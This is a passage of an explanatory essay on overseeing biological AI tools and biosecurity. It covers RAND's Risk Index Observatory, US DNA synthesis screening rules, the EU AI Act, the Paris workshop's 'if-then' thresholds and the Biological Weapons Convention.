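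Vetted reviewers could check the ratings without the names becoming public. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) describes a recent precedent in biosecurity. The Geneva-based organisation IBBIS co-authored a paper on whether DNA suppliers' screening software can detect AI-designed proteins, and a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to the paper's hazardous data. Under a similar arrangement, independent scientists could rate a sample of the index's finalists and publish how often they agreed with the original team.

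### The Risk Index Observatory

Any fixed list of advanced tools goes out of date quickly. Most of the finalists had come out in the 18 months before the team did its research. If the field keeps up that pace, most frontier tools will be missing from the index by about the end of 2026. In January 2026, Zakaria was already pointing to newer "capabilities leaps", including AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and a finding by Microsoft researchers that some AI-generated sequences could pass DNA suppliers' screening. That finding prompted work on better detection.

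RAND plans to track and assess new tools continuously through a platform called the Risk Index Observatory, or RIO. RAND still describes the platform as in development, and it had apparently not launched by early December 2026.

According to RAND, the Observatory will eventually search the web automatically for new biological tools. A language model specialised in the field will do an initial risk screening based on their technical descriptions and help prioritise them for expert review. This would cover far more tools than a small team could read about. However, the screening depends on how developers describe their work, so a tool with a vague or modest description could get a low priority, and experts might review it late or not at all. Regular checks on a random sample of low-priority tools would show how often that happens.

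The Observatory will have a public website with summaries and charts, while more detailed assessments will be open only to trusted government audiences. That should limit the hazard of publishing a list and let officials see which tools the warnings are about. Academic critics would not be able to check the ratings unless RAND gave some of those critics access too.

Developers will get a calculator that estimates their model's risk from the characteristics and release plans they enter, and suggests voluntary safeguards. The university group in the invented example could use it to see how putting the program online would change the risk, while it could still choose a more limited release. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. Because it will depend on honest answers and voluntary use, it will probably help well-meaning developers who have not thought about misuse,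 but do little about those who don't care.

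## How Zakaria would oversee AI in the life sciences

In her 2024 article for The Biologist, Zakaria argues for a "suite of interventions" ranging from guidelines a sector writes for itself to international treaties. A law could bind developers who would ignore RAND's voluntary risk calculator, but she doubts that legislation can keep pace with the science.

### Binding and voluntary rules

Zakaria's main example of a law that became outdated is the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms. It dates from 2001, before today's gene-editing tools existed, and in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that it also covered gene-edited organisms. Zakaria writes that the directive has effectively prevented any genetic changes to crops and animals meant for human consumption in the EU. This is slightly overstated, since farmers in Spain and Portugal grow a genetically modified maize, but the law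 has been slow to change. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to relax it for many gene-edited plants only in December 2025.

Her other example is embryo research. Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of an early structure called the primitive streak. Scientists can now build models of embryos from stem cells, which don't follow the usual course of development. *Ethical, legal, regulatory, and policy issues concerning embryoids*, a 2023 literature review, counted 23 publications that found it unclear what existing law means for these models. In the UK, experts responded with a code of practice, which Zakaria describes as a stopgap.

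Experts can write and revise a code like this without waiting for a parliament. But Zakaria says that codes and guidelines accumulate into a patchwork, which makes it hard to cooperate across borders or enforce any common standard.

Both of her examples are laws that define their scope by a technique or a stage of development. They are good evidence that such laws go out of date, but weaker evidence against laws that regulate results.

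Zakaria organises her proposals around the UK's Biological Security Strategy. Researchers would first identify the riskiest tools and datasets, and independent red teams would test tools before release. Enforceable guidelines, screening, disease surveillance and microbial forensics (tracing a microbe to its source) would deter misuse. If these failed, governments would rely on medical countermeasures prepared in advance. She divides the work among industry, academics and government but leaves open the hard question of which measures should be compulsory.

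### The gaps she named, and where they stand

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models to the US government if training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower than the general one. Zakaria pointed out that many powerful biological tools, including AlphaFold, were trained with too little computing power to reach even the lower threshold.

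President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about six weeks after her article appeared, which widened the gap she described. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on frontier models in the United States as "mostly voluntary". Zakaria had listed the order among the flexible alternatives to hard law. A president can create such measures quickly, but their weakness is that the next president can remove them just as fast.

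The EU's AI Act is more durable, but Zakaria criticised its scope. The Act addresses the risk that general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could help someone make a biological weapon, but it does not cover the many specialised design tools. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most biological tools still appear to fall outside them, because a program that only predicts protein structures, for example, is not general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and this exemption would cover many university tools.

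Synthesis screening has changed the most. Zakaria wrote in 2024 that commercial DNA suppliers had no obligation to check orders for harmful sequences and that practice differed between companies and countries. She welcomed two voluntary efforts: new guidance from the UK government and the work of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

Her account left out an American measure that was already partly binding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government page, the White House released a framework in April 2024 under which recipients of federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that met its requirements. In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

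The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, explains how it works in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening software, whereas the earlier framework let suppliers vouch for themselves.

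The policy also covers benchtop DNA synthesisers. New machines may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

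The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It is also an executive measure, so a future president could revise it, and NIST's part depends on funding. NTI wants Congress to close the gap and points to bipartisan bills in both chambers. One Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

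Biosecurity experts mostly see the policy as progress. 王 (2026) quotes three of them in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes it but finds some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. She adds that there are ways to modify DNA without ordering it, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

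The policy fits what Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe as a "progression of reactive steps" since 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the terms of Zakaria's 2023 study, this would be reactionary policy. Voluntary practice came first, and the government could then make it compulsory, which supports her view that voluntary and compulsory oversight can work together.

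### Why controls on chatbots fit biological tools poorly

In the January 2026 webinar, Zakaria argues that governments can't simply extend the rules for language models to biological tools. Chatbot developers rely on content filters and training models to refuse harmful requests. These methods suit a system that answers questions in words. A biological tool may produce a sequence or structure with both good and bad uses, so there may be no obviously bad request to refuse.

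In the slides, Zakaria also says that many of the tools need only modest computing power and open datasets, so governments can't control them by restricting exports of advanced chips or watching a few giant data centres. Developers often release the tools openly, and nobody can recall them once people around the world have copied them. Because the work takes place in dozens of countries with different rules, a strict law in one country doesn't affect most developers.

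Her point about computing power holds for most tools, but a few of the largest protein and genome models needed enough of it to exceed the biological threshold in Biden's order. Open release is a problem for language models too, since users can strip the safeguards from any model they download. The contrast is therefore strongest between small, open biological tools and chatbots that a company runs on its own servers.

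If release can't be undone, the best time to assess a tool is before it is released. Checks when a digital design is turned into physical material are also valuable, because they work whatever tool produced the design and wherever its developer lives. Synthesis screening is therefore more important to Zakaria's approach than its brief treatment in her article suggests.

### The Wellcome study

Ten days after Zakaria's article, RAND Europe published a much broader study for Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. The study, *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks*, covers engineering biology, human embryology, neurotechnology and organoids (small lab-grown tissues that mimic organs). The researchers treated AI and data platforms as a theme across all four technologies, and looked at AI mainly as a research tool.

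The study has two main reports, one on the science and one on its oversight. Zakaria is the first of the oversight report's eleven named authors, according to *Regulating emerging technologies* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the report's main findings.

The team combined desk research with an analysis of publication data, interviews, an assessment of strengths and weaknesses, and an online exercise to collect expert judgements. They also wrote 16 short overviews of how the UK, the United States, the EU and international forums oversee the technologies, and 12 case studies from around the world. This is a wider base of evidence than the 2023 pilot had. The methods are well suited to finding out what rules exist and what experts think of them, but they can't measure whether a rule prevents harm.

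The study ends with eight priorities, which fall into four groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Make existing rules easier to follow | Map the relevant rules and connect them into networks |
| Work across borders | Find practical common ground on governance; coordinate plans to reduce risk |
| Keep up with the science | Support and scale up new forms of oversight; build in learning and flexibility; prepare for future developments |
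| Make oversight fair and trusted | Build equity into all oversight; involve the public early |

Engineering biology shows why Zakaria and colleagues emphasise maps and alignment. They found that oversight differs so much between countries that it obstructs international collaboration. Vázquez describes a "labyrinth" of sometimes conflicting rules in *Is policy keeping up with science and technology breakthroughs?*, Wellcome's own commentary on the study. The divergence has continued. SSAC's *Review of International Competition and Collaboration Opportunities* (2026), from Scotland's science advisers, notes that some countries have separate rules for genetically modified and "precision-bred" organisms.

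A team in England and a partner in France might want to edit wheat to survive hotter summers. In England, the plant might qualify as precision-bred and face lighter rules. In France, it would count as a genetically modified organism until the relaxed EU rules take effect. If the team used an AI model to choose the edits, neither set of rules would necessarily cover the model.

An oversight map would show the researchers which rules apply at each stage and whom to ask. It would save them time, but the rules would still conflict, so the study also calls for international alignment. The UK is experimenting with a regulatory "sandbox", which Vázquez describes as a controlled setting where regulators and scientists test new approaches before using them nationally. *The governance of engineering biology*, advice to the UK government from January 2025, recommends regulating products by their properties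 instead of by the technology behind them. Such a rule would probably have become outdated more slowly than the EU directive.

Product rules apply late in development, though, and a harmful design may never become a product that anyone submits for approval. For biosecurity, the study's call for coordinated risk reduction therefore has to cover tools and materials too.

### The Paris workshop and "if-then" thresholds

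On 11 February 2025, RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris alongside the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions filled in questionnaires beforehand and met in three sessions, on risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration. Zakaria wrote the workshop report, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), with six others. Its recommendations are those of the participants.

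The most concrete idea was "if-then" thresholds, which tie a measurable trigger to a response agreed in advance. For example, a town that tests the water at its swimming beach might close the beach if the bacteria count rises above a set level, then test every day until the count falls. Officials don't have to predict how many swimmers would become ill or debate closure while people are already in the water.

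For AI, the trigger could be a score on a safety test, and the response an outside review before release. The participants liked the approach because it allows timely action even when nobody can quantify the overall risk. The US National Academies also recommended it as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025).

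Unlike a beach, which has an agreed test, a known safe level and an authority that can close it, biological AI has none of these in a settled form. According to NTI's account of the meeting, technical experts need to agree on which capabilities pose unacceptable risks, and politicians need to support those definitions. No one can cut off access to a tool once it is openly released, so its developer would have to test it before release.

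The workshop participants proposed eight actions. They wanted investment in measuring risk and in safe test environments, international standards, and better coordination among government agencies. They also suggested "coalitions of the willing", with bodies such as the World Health Organization as focal points, so that countries ready to act need not wait for the others. The remaining proposals were scenario planning, clear communication about risk, and a commitment to innovate responsibly. The workshop drew on what Attal-Juncqua and colleagues call "advanced industrial economies", so it provides little evidence of what other countries would accept.

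### The Biological Weapons Convention

Zakaria wants governments to make more use of the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report serious outbreaks. She thinks both can help countries agree on the risks and on common policies.

The Convention bans biological weapons whatever their origin or method of production, so a weapon designed with AI is already illegal. Yet RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a summary of the Paris project, describes the Convention as poorly suited to the challenges of current AI. The ban is broad, but the treaty has no inspectors, and it reaches companies and individuals only through national law. It could help governments agree on what national rules should achieve, but it is unlikely to work as a regulator of software.

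### Objections

A sceptic could say that only people who were already careful follow voluntary measures, and that doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The White House acknowledges in its new screening policy that responsible DNA suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

Zakaria's mix of measures partly answers this. A person who ignores every code about software may still need to buy DNA, and a binding check at that point doesn't depend on their goodwill. But the check has to cover all buyers, and the American one does not yet. Extending it has wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

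Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without a new treaty, because they want to keep access to the US market. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Market pressure does not constrain a government that makes its own DNA.

An equivalent of compulsory screening is harder to find for AI models. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, wants more than voluntary safeguards and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026). His proposal is close to the Paris participants' approach, and the triggers would bind developers only if a law or contract backed them.

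Zakaria shares the worry that controls will burden useful research, and says that governance should not stifle innovation that could improve lives. Broad restrictions would most hurt researchers with little money, because they depend on free tools. At a February 2026 panel covered in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), one speaker praised the Global Risk Index and favoured assessing tools before release, but called it a huge mistake to equate open source with danger. The speaker proposed stricter rules for the most capable tools, with access for vetted researchers, and no blanket limits on the rest.

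This is the best answer available, though it depends on ratings that outsiders can't yet check. Even well-targeted rules take work to apply. Esvelt expects the US screening policy to greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers, who oversee safety at research institutions.

### High-risk pathogen experiments

Zakaria appears to have taken no public position on how governments should review high-risk experiments on pathogens, such as work that might make a virus spread more easily. Her article and slides cover tools, data, screening and preparedness, but not which experiments funders should refuse or who should decide. In the 2023 policy game, the players, not Zakaria, proposed regulating certain research.

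The US government adopted a policy on such research in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). According to the headline, the policy also calls for monitoring dangers from AI, so the review of experiments and oversight of biological software are starting to overlap.
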